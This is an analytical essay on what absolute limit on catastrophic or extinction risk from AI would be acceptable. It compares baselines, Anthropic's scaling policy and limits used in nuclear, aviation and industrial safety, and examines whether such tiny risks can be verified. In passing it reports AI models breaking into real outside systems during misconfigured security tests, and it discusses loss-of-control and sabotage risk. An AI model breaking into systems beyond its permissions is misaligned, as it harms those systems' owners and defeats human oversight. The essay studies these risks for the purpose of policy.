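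*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines that developers use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. If we treat the original 0.1% as the pre-AI risk, the tenth release is 20% riskier on a post-AI baseline but more than 500% riskier on a pre-AI one. The paper warns that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about what affects the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation requires an absolute standard, because someone has to decide what total is unacceptable.

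Fixed baselines have problems too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a standard frozen in 2023 could handicap a careful developer if others use weaker safeguards, and that companies might not be able to keep to it without industry-wide rules. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for example, the risk of a homemade virus would rise even if nobody released another model.

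A company can also use a fixed baseline in one part of its policy and a moving one in another. According to the Forum, in 2025 Anthropic compared the dangers of a model without safeguards to the world of 2023, but let competitors' behaviour influence which safeguards it required. So Anthropic could find a model dangerous by the fixed baseline and still not require the safeguards needed to protect people from it.

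### How Anthropic changed its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This standard was absolute but not numerical. Version 3 of the policy dropped it. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026.

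Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe (the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence) low. For models that could automate much of AI research, for instance, Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development closely, test the models' behaviour and publish reports on the risk. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that even the best-funded governments could not use or steal such models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

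Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that what matters to society is the total risk, which depends on every developer, so no company can solve the problem alone. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

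Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that every commitment in the earlier policy was conditional in principle, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They also note that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. Under version 3, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves used to be a commitment for more capable models and is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place, and it later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

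Special rules apply if Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. In its regular risk report, it then has to explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how much this comparison influenced its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

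If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if it considers its marginal contribution limited.

These rules make the reasoning public, which is better than weakening a safeguard quietly, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. The comparison also includes the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Those risks are unavoidable for Anthropic, but its competitors can say the same about the risks from Anthropic's models. If every company reasons this way, each can approve its own model while the total risk becomes as high as any of them fears.

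The rules may not have made much difference so far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low.

Comparisons with competitors can also make a company more careful. Anthropic makes three commitments of this kind, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress by automating research:

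| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make this argument | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
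| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

All three commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects often to lack the information to tell whether they apply. In the most worrying case, which falls between the ones they cover, several companies are close together and none can show that its models are safe. None of the commitments would then force a delay.

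This could matter soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, but does not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to commitments a company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company that compares its policy with Anthropic's would then have a lower baseline, even if no model had become more dangerous.

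### Would it help if one company paused?

The LessWrong critic of marginal risk argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk can't be far below the total. If the industry has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, a tenth of that is still 1%, which is an enormous risk for one company to impose. The critic also compares AI companies to careless virus laboratories. A laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month can't excuse itself by pointing to another that is equally careless.

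Anthropic's supporters can reply that a company's share of the risk is not the same as how much a pause would reduce the risk. Suppose customers want agents to do a billion tasks a year. A careful company does half of them, with a one in 10^12 chance of catastrophe per task, and a careless rival does the other half at ten times that risk.

| What the careful company does | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
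| Continues with strong safeguards | 0.55% |
| Pauses, and its customers do without agents | 0.5% |
| Pauses, and all its customers switch to the rival | 1% |
| Continues, but weakens its safeguards to the rival's level | 1% |

Pausing raises total risk if more than a tenth of the careful company's work moves to the rival. Anthropic's argument can therefore be correct, but it only supports staying in business with strong safeguards. A company that weakens its safeguards to its rival's level creates the same total risk as if it had paused and lost every customer to the rival. The argument also fails if the company is no safer than its rival, because customers who switch then add no risk. Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much safer the company is, which it has an incentive to overestimate.

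The example leaves out a leading company's effect on the rest of the industry. Such a company can do safety research and set an example, as Anthropic emphasises, but it can also make everyone move faster. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, acknowledges this tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants the industry to slow down. The essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of AI progress, and describes first steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

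A law that bound every developer would largely remove the reason for comparing companies with each other, since a careful company would not have to fear losing customers to a careless one. Williams and Freund think Anthropic does less to get stronger regulation than its own argument implies it should, though they recognise that the political environment makes this difficult.

### Competitors compared with humans

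Like a human baseline, a competitor baseline doesn't show how high the total risk is or stop that risk from growing when developers run more copies of an agent.

Competitor baselines are more practical to test than human ones. A developer can give its own model and a competitor's public model the same dangerous task thousands of times, which would be slow and expensive with people. These tests help compare what the models can do, but they show less about hidden safeguards and almost nothing about how often either model would cause a catastrophe.

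A new AI model can raise a competitor baseline, but it doesn't raise a human baseline, at least if that means people working without AI. The companies that raise the competitor baseline are also the ones that want looser limits. A regulator who combined the two baselines could lose track of the human comparison. If the first agent is allowed to be 100 times as dangerous as a human, and each later one is allowed to be 20% more dangerous than the last, the tenth successor could be about 620 times as dangerous as a human, even though nobody approved a multiple above 100.

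## What absolute limit would be low enough?

Comparisons with humans or competitors can't ensure that the total risk stays low, so someone has to choose a level. Regulators in other industries chose theirs decades ago:

| Field | Limit | Unit | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, deaths soon after an accident | 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million | per year | An average person near a plant |
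| US nuclear power, cancer | 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from other causes, or about 2 in a million | per year | People near a plant |
| Aviation | 1 in a billion for each kind of catastrophic failure | per flight-hour | Everyone on one aircraft |
| British industry, workers | 1 in 1,000 | per year | One worker |
| British industry, the public | 1 in 10,000 | per year | One person |
| British industry, accidents that kill 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | per year | Everyone near one site |

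The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set the nuclear goals. They are policy, not law, but they have influenced its rules on when owners must improve existing plants. For aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how to calculate the average probability of a failure per flight-hour.

The British figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE treats risks above these levels as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. Below them, a company must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE considers a yearly risk to any one person of less than one in a million broadly acceptable and seldom asks companies to reduce it further.

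### Absolute limits that began as comparisons

Several of these limits started from a baseline. The nuclear goals, for example, are defined as a percentage of the risks Americans already face. When the regulator adopted them in 1986, about 40 in 100,000 Americans died in accidents each year. By 2023 the figure was about 66, largely because of drug overdoses, which US statistics mostly count as accidents. Read literally, the goal based on accidental deaths had become about 65% looser for reasons unrelated to nuclear plants. Analysts avoid this by using a fixed figure, usually 5 in 10 million.

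The aviation limit is also based on past accident rates. According to European guidance, older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators thought new designs should do no worse. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together as less than one accident in 10 million flight-hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident, each kind must occur less than once in a billion flight-hours.

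HSE based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on the risk the public had been willing to tolerate from the refineries and gas terminals at Canvey Island in Essex.

An absolute limit can therefore start as a comparison, provided that someone then fixes the number. A new aircraft with a bad record doesn't loosen the limit for the next one, whereas a dangerous new AI model can loosen a competitor baseline. But the regulators had suitable baselines to start from. They could compare new aircraft with earlier ones, and a power station with the other dangers its neighbours face. It's much less clear what the baseline for human extinction should be.

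### Why limits for one person don't work for everyone

Suppose a regulator applied the nuclear safety goal for accidents to AI and allowed each person a 5 in 10 million chance per year of dying in an AI catastrophe. If 10,000 people live near a nuclear plant, this limit allows an average of one death in 200 years. If the catastrophe is human extinction, all 8 billion people face the risk, and the same limit allows 4,000 expected deaths a year. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but the expected number of deaths is 800,000 times as high for extinction.

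If a catastrophe would kill everyone, an annual risk of one in a million, which HSE finds broadly acceptable for an individual, would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. That figure is an average, since almost every year would have no deaths from this risk and all of them would come in the year the catastrophe happened.

This calculation counts only people alive today. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years, about 100 trillion people are still to be born. A one in a million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. Some philosophers object to counting future people this way because people who are never born can't lose anything. On their view, the expected loss stays at 8,000 lives, which is still far more than airline crashes kill in a typical year.

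Regulators do have limits for accidents that kill many people, and we can try extending them to extinction. HSE's limit of one in 5,000 for 50 deaths allows an average of one death per century. Keeping that average the same for 8 billion deaths gives a limit of one in 800 billion per year. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites is stricter about large accidents, because each tenfold increase in deaths requires a hundredfold lower probability:

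| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guideline, per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion, if we extend the rule | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

The risk from asteroids alone is higher than either of the extended rules would allow. An asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. The rules are meant for single sites, where a surrounding society can send ambulances and rebuild. They suggest that a limit for extinction should be far below one in a million, but we can't use them to choose the number.

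### Limits for experiments that might destroy the world

Physicists faced this question before AI developers did. In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists used astronomical data to put an upper limit on the risk. If such collisions were dangerous, those caused by cosmic rays should already have produced visible disasters elsewhere in the universe.

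In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised how both groups interpreted their results. One group's main bound was a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe. With six billion people then alive, that allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent pointed out that nobody would call an experiment safe on the grounds that it would kill no more than 120 people.

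These were upper bounds, not estimates, and the second group also had theoretical reasons to believe the disaster was impossible. Kent objected that the physicists had calculated a small number first and then declared it small enough, but did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

To find a better standard, Kent looked at how governments limit radiation hazards. Matching those policies would require a risk of catastrophe no higher than about one in 10 billion per year, or less than one expected death a year, even if we ignore future generations and feel no special aversion to losing everyone at once. Kent argued that counting future lives could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower.

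A more famous limit comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that its heat might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, supposedly decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

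The evidence for this story is poor. It comes from a magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959, 17 years after the event. Compton didn't give the number in his own 1956 memoir, where he wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later denied that there had ever been any chance of this. Some accounts change the figure to one in three million, which is nine times lower. So "three in a million" is weak evidence of what anyone decided in 1942, and it gives no reason why that level of risk would be acceptable.

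Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has nevertheless borrowed Compton's name for the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very advanced AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, models one part of it, the probability that a weaker AI system successfully supervises a stronger one. Developers are meant to estimate the constant, and a limit would have to set its maximum value.

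### What people have proposed for AI

Developers and governments have mostly not set numerical limits on risk. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety, and 16 developers signed separate commitments. But the thresholds that followed are largely qualitative or describe what a model can do, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a research workshop. For example, a policy may forbid giving "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon without defining how much uplift is meaningful.

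*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they state the risk they will tolerate. One developer got 4%. Its policy refers to "severe harm" and "acceptable" levels of risk but defines neither, and it has no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. In an earlier review of five companies' policies, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI researchers Collman, Rogero and Brewer found that none gives the level of risk the company considers acceptable after all its precautions. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

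*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says a limit should ideally be expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a stated period, such as expected deaths per year. Until people can measure severity well, it says, a limit could instead set a probability for a described event. Its example is a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

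The 10% in the example illustrates the format and isn't a recommendation. As a real limit it would be very lax, since it would allow a 65% chance of at least one such attack within a decade. The ideal version has a different problem, because a limit of 8,000 expected deaths a year counts 8,000 certain deaths the same as a one in a million chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time needs a separate limit for it.

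Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has argued that extinction risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought people would accept something close to one in 100 million per year. He made the argument in December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

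That figure matches the asteroid record well, and it is appealing because if AI adds no more risk than nature does, the total at most doubles. It is also another baseline expressed as a fixed number. But we tolerate most natural disasters because we can't prevent them. People could decide not to build a dangerous AI system, so they may reasonably want its risk to be lower.

Russell also argued, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), that if a one in 10 million chance per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The meltdown figure is questionable, because US regulators use a much looser benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, about one in 10,000 per reactor-year. But making the extinction limit only 10 to 100 times stricter is lenient toward AI, because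 extinction would kill at least 100,000 times as many people as even a very bad meltdown.

Here are the numerical limits for extinction side by side:

| Limit | Reasoning | Expected deaths with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million, once (attributed to Compton) | None recorded | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100 million per year (Russell) | Similar to the risk from asteroids | 80 per year |
| 1 in a billion per year (Russell's stricter figure) | A hundredth of an acceptable risk of meltdown | 8 per year |
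| 1 in 10 billion per year (Kent, for physics experiments) | Consistent with limits on radiation | 0.8 per year |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss how to set a limit but recommend no particular level. They suggest using limits on risk mainly to work out which capabilities should trigger which safeguards. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide which safety measures are adequate. This makes the limit less vulnerable to one bad estimate, but someone still has to choose its level.

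How strict a limit is in practice also depends on its safety margin and on whether it covers each danger separately or all of them together. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should leave a margin for errors in their tests, safeguards that fail and models that improve after testing, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. If a developer allows a one in a million risk for each of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the total could be three in a million. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers seldom explain in their policies how to add up such risks.

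### How far current estimates are from these limits

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of developing AI recklessly. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, responded by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger considers current risks low, and his estimate assumes that developers don't put proper safeguards in place.

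Other well-known estimates give no time frame. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists several, including 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10% to 25% from Amodei for a catastrophic outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

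To compare these estimates with yearly limits, we need to spread them over some period. A century is generous for the estimates without a deadline, because it makes the yearly risk small.

| Estimate | Period | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | 10 years | over 1% | over a million times as high |
| Hinton, 10% to 20% | 100 years (assumed) | 0.1% to 0.2% | 100,000 to 220,000 times |
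| Median researcher, 5% | 100 years (assumed) | 0.05% | 50,000 times |

Russell has said that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which roughly matches the table. On Hubinger's estimate, even Compton's supposed limit would be used up in about two and a half hours.

These estimates are not measurements. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". The estimates also cover different events, and they are forecasts about future systems, whereas a regulator would have to apply a limit to particular agents. The agents in use today may well be much safer than those future systems.

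Still, doubting the estimates isn't enough to bring the risk under the limit. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger is probably wrong and the real risk is zero, but allows a one in 1,000 chance that Hubinger is right. Their overall estimate is about one in 100,000 per year, which is 1,000 times Russell's limit. To get below the limit, they would have to be 99.9999% sure that Hubinger is wrong.

Scribner also quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, who considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If the chance of nuclear war were one in 1,000 per year, and an AI catastrophe were 100 times less likely, the risk from AI would again be one in 100,000. LeCun may well think the risk is far lower, but his comparison alone doesn't show that it would meet the limit.

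By most published estimates, the risk from the future systems that people worry about would exceed even a limit of one in 10,000, so the choice between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion makes little difference at the moment.

### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Many people would object to comparing AI with asteroids because asteroids have no benefits. If AI could end poverty and cure most diseases, perhaps we should accept much more risk from it than from a particle collider. Even Collman and colleagues, who think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, ask companies to halt when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits, rather than at a fixed level of risk.

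In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out what this kind of weighing might imply. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. People can stop using AI at any time and keep what they have gained.

To compare money with lives, Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Economists base such figures on choices like how much extra pay workers want for a dangerous job. One more year of AI then adds 10% to consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times that consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so people should carry on. In general, they should continue as long as:

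risk per year < growth per year / value of a year of life

With 10% growth and a value of six, the highest acceptable risk at the start is about 1.7% per year, or 1.7 million times Russell's limit.

As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Once it reaches ten, the 1% risk is no longer worth taking and people should stop. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma):

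| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2.4% |

All three values of γ are within the range that economists commonly use, yet the acceptable chance of extinction varies from about one in 40 to one in three. The model shows what the answer depends on, but it would be a poor basis for regulation. Its value for a year of life is also doubtful. A roofer who accepts a small risk for higher pay expects his children to outlive him, so we can't infer from his wages how much pay he would require to accept a risk of dying along with them.

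The model also compares using AI now with never using it. If waiting ten years would make AI much safer, people could get most of the benefits later at lower risk, and accepting a 1% yearly risk now might be foolish even though it passes the test. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and that it has trouble with harms nobody can quantify.

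A fixed limit avoids these calculations. Companies can't get around it by promising enormous benefits, and it protects people who would share the danger but not the profits. But it can forbid something that makes everyone safer, such as the agents in the earlier example that made dangerous virus experiments less risky. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the net change in risk, but that would make the limit relative again and bring back the arguments about what would have happened without AI.

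British safety law combines the two methods. It sets a limit on risk that benefits can hardly ever justify exceeding, and below that limit companies have to weigh the cost of each precaution against the lives it would save. For extinction, even the weighing would be very demanding. The British government values preventing one death at roughly £2 million when it plans roads. At that value, a measure that lowered the yearly risk of extinction from two in a million to one in a million would be worth roughly £16 billion a year, because it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations. A developer might have to spend much more than that, because the law requires precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

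### Delay has victims too

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent most deaths from disease and old age, postponing it would mean many people die unnecessarily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Such a patient might sensibly accept a considerable chance of dying in surgery.

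Suppose AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, about 0.75% of everyone alive, from the day it arrived. If we count only people living today and treat every death alike, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. AI is very unlikely to work that fast, because new treatments take time to test and manufacture. If it would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by only 0.075 percentage points.

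The argument is strongest when AI is already fairly safe. Delaying AI by a year to reduce the chance of extinction from one in a million to one in 100 million would save about 8,000 expected lives, but six million people would die whom AI could have saved, even if it prevented only a tenth of deaths. On this view, a ceiling as low as Russell's would be a terrible mistake. But if the risk is 10%, as Hinton and others guess, and delay could reduce it to 5%, the delay would save 400 million expected lives. That would justify waiting almost seven years if AI would prevent every death, or 67 years if it would prevent a tenth of them. People who take the argument seriously should therefore want a long delay if the current estimates are right, provided that the delay makes AI safer.

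The conclusion also depends heavily on leaving out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that if we count everyone who might ever live, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different views of whose lives count. But a regulator would need to decide whose lives count before choosing a limit, and the answers differ by a factor of millions.

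Russell objects to a different part of the argument, comparing the AI race to Russian roulette in which companies gamble with the future of the species (reported in Fortune, 2026). A patient agrees to surgery and chooses the surgeon, but nobody has asked most of the world's people whether they want to take the risk from AI, and the companies taking it expect to profit.

Existing limits take consent into account. HSE lets a worker face ten times the risk it allows for a member of the public, partly because workers know about the danger and get paid. But consent can't require everyone to agree, or one person could ground every aircraft that flies over a house. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk because they have only a year to live. The objection does show that an AI company shouldn't decide for everyone, even if its calculation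 is correct.

### Who should decide?

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation, where airlines and manufacturers don't choose the acceptable rate of crashes. Until that happens, they want developers to publish their own limits, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. They argue that every developer already sets an implicit limit through the safeguards it chooses, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell what that limit is.

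If a company published a limit, outsiders could at least argue with it. Collman and colleagues expect that an honest figure would show the risk to be unacceptable, and that this is why companies avoid giving one. A company that believes its risk is tiny has less to fear from publishing, though it would have to defend its estimate.

Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve the public directly, such as through panels of people with different stakes in the decision. A panel's conclusion would depend heavily on who sat on it. Before a public event on AI at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The organisers acknowledge that people chose to attend, and that their question was worded slightly differently from the one put to researchers. A panel of volunteers could be just as unrepresentative,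 and a randomly chosen panel would have to learn the subject from experts who disagree.

A panel might also struggle to choose between one in a million and one in 100 million, because both sound negligible. It would probably help to tell members that the first means 8,000 expected deaths a year and the second means 80. They would need to discuss questions on which technical experts have no special authority, such as how much future generations matter and whether a cure for cancer is worth a small chance of extinction.

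Nuclear and aviation regulators mostly set limits for people in their own countries. An American limit on extinction risk from AI would apply to a danger that everyone faces, but about 96% of people live elsewhere and can't vote in American elections. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories from around the world, want governments to agree on which risks are universally unacceptable. Agreeing on a number would be harder. Countries that expect to lead in AI would get more of the benefits, so they may accept a higher risk than countries that would share only the danger.

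## Can anyone check whether an AI agent meets an absolute limit?

The main objection to absolute limits is that nobody can measure risks this small. An agent with a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year will probably look the same as an agent with a one in 1,000 chance for as long as anyone watches them. Regulators of older technologies deal with this problem partly by testing and partly by argument, and both are harder with AI.

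### How much testing would it take?

Suppose a system has a risk *r* of failing in any given year, and the years are independent. The chance that it runs for *n* years without failing is (1 − r)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the risk is lower than *r*. The two meet when:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3% a year, but no more than that. For the limits discussed so far, the rule requires very long records:

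| Limit per year | Years without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (core damage in a US reactor) | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell) | 300 million |
| 1 in 10 billion (Kent) | 30 billion, more than twice the age of the universe |

A thousand separate systems could each contribute 3,000 of the three million years needed, but copies of one agent don't count as separate systems because they share the same flaws. Making decisions faster doesn't shorten the wait either. The fleet of 10,000 copies in the earlier example makes 10^11 decisions a year, so an annual limit of one in a million allows a risk of 10^-17 per decision. Showing that the risk is this low takes 3 × 10^17 decisions without a catastrophe, which would take the fleet three million years.

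Conditions also have to stay the same throughout the count. Developers replace their models every few months, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new model.

Simulated tests can run much faster than real time, but a catastrophe can't happen in a simulation, so testers have to look for smaller warning signs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models. The search found four cases in which a model broke into real outside systems, and nothing else as severe. All four happened during security tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. If the transcripts are independent and the search missed nothing, the rule of three puts the chance of something worse below about one in 160 million per transcript. A company that produced a billion transcripts a year could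 still expect up to six such events in that time.

Confidence can come from understanding a system as well as from testing it. We can believe that a pocket calculator won't kill everyone without three million years of records, because we understand what calculators can do. A developer can make a similar argument about an agent, based on how it works and what it has access to, but the resulting risk estimate is only as reliable as that argument.

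### When the analysis itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate a tiny risk, they are really giving the risk on the assumption that their analysis is sound. The theory behind it could be false, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full risk is therefore:

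P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion. If one in 1,000 such analyses has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is one in 10,000, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in 10 million. That is 100 times the developer's figure, so a more precise calculation would hardly change the total. To get the total below one in 100 million, the developer would have to reduce the rate of serious flaws to below one in 10,000 analyses.

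Physicists made an error of this kind in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

A flawed analysis doesn't make disaster likely. A bridge will usually stay up even if an engineer made a mistake in proving it safe. So the formula requires a guess about how dangerous an agent would be if the argument for its safety failed. Anyone can remove the problem by guessing low enough, but with a limit of one in 100 million, the guess has to be very low.

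How often do analyses of AI risk contain mistakes? There is no good estimate, but Anthropic's work over the past year includes several:

- Its first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case. Anthropic noticed the gap while preparing files for METR.
- It processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report that disclosed this also raised Anthropic's February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.
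- It summarised a staff survey in a way that counted a missing answer as a "no", as METR found.

Anthropic disclosed the first two itself, and nobody has reported serious harm from any of them. Still, a company that finds several mistakes in a year can't plausibly claim that only one analysis in 1,000 is flawed.

### What does "very low" mean?

Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what the developer intended. The series began with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The rating has since risen:

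| Date | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February attaches no probability to "very low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, finds no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". The UN's climate panel, by contrast, defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Anthropic's "very low" could mean one in 1,000 per year, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit, or one in a billion, which is well within it. The February report doesn't clearly separate "very low" from "low" either, since it rates three of its four risks "very low" and just afterwards describes all four as "low".

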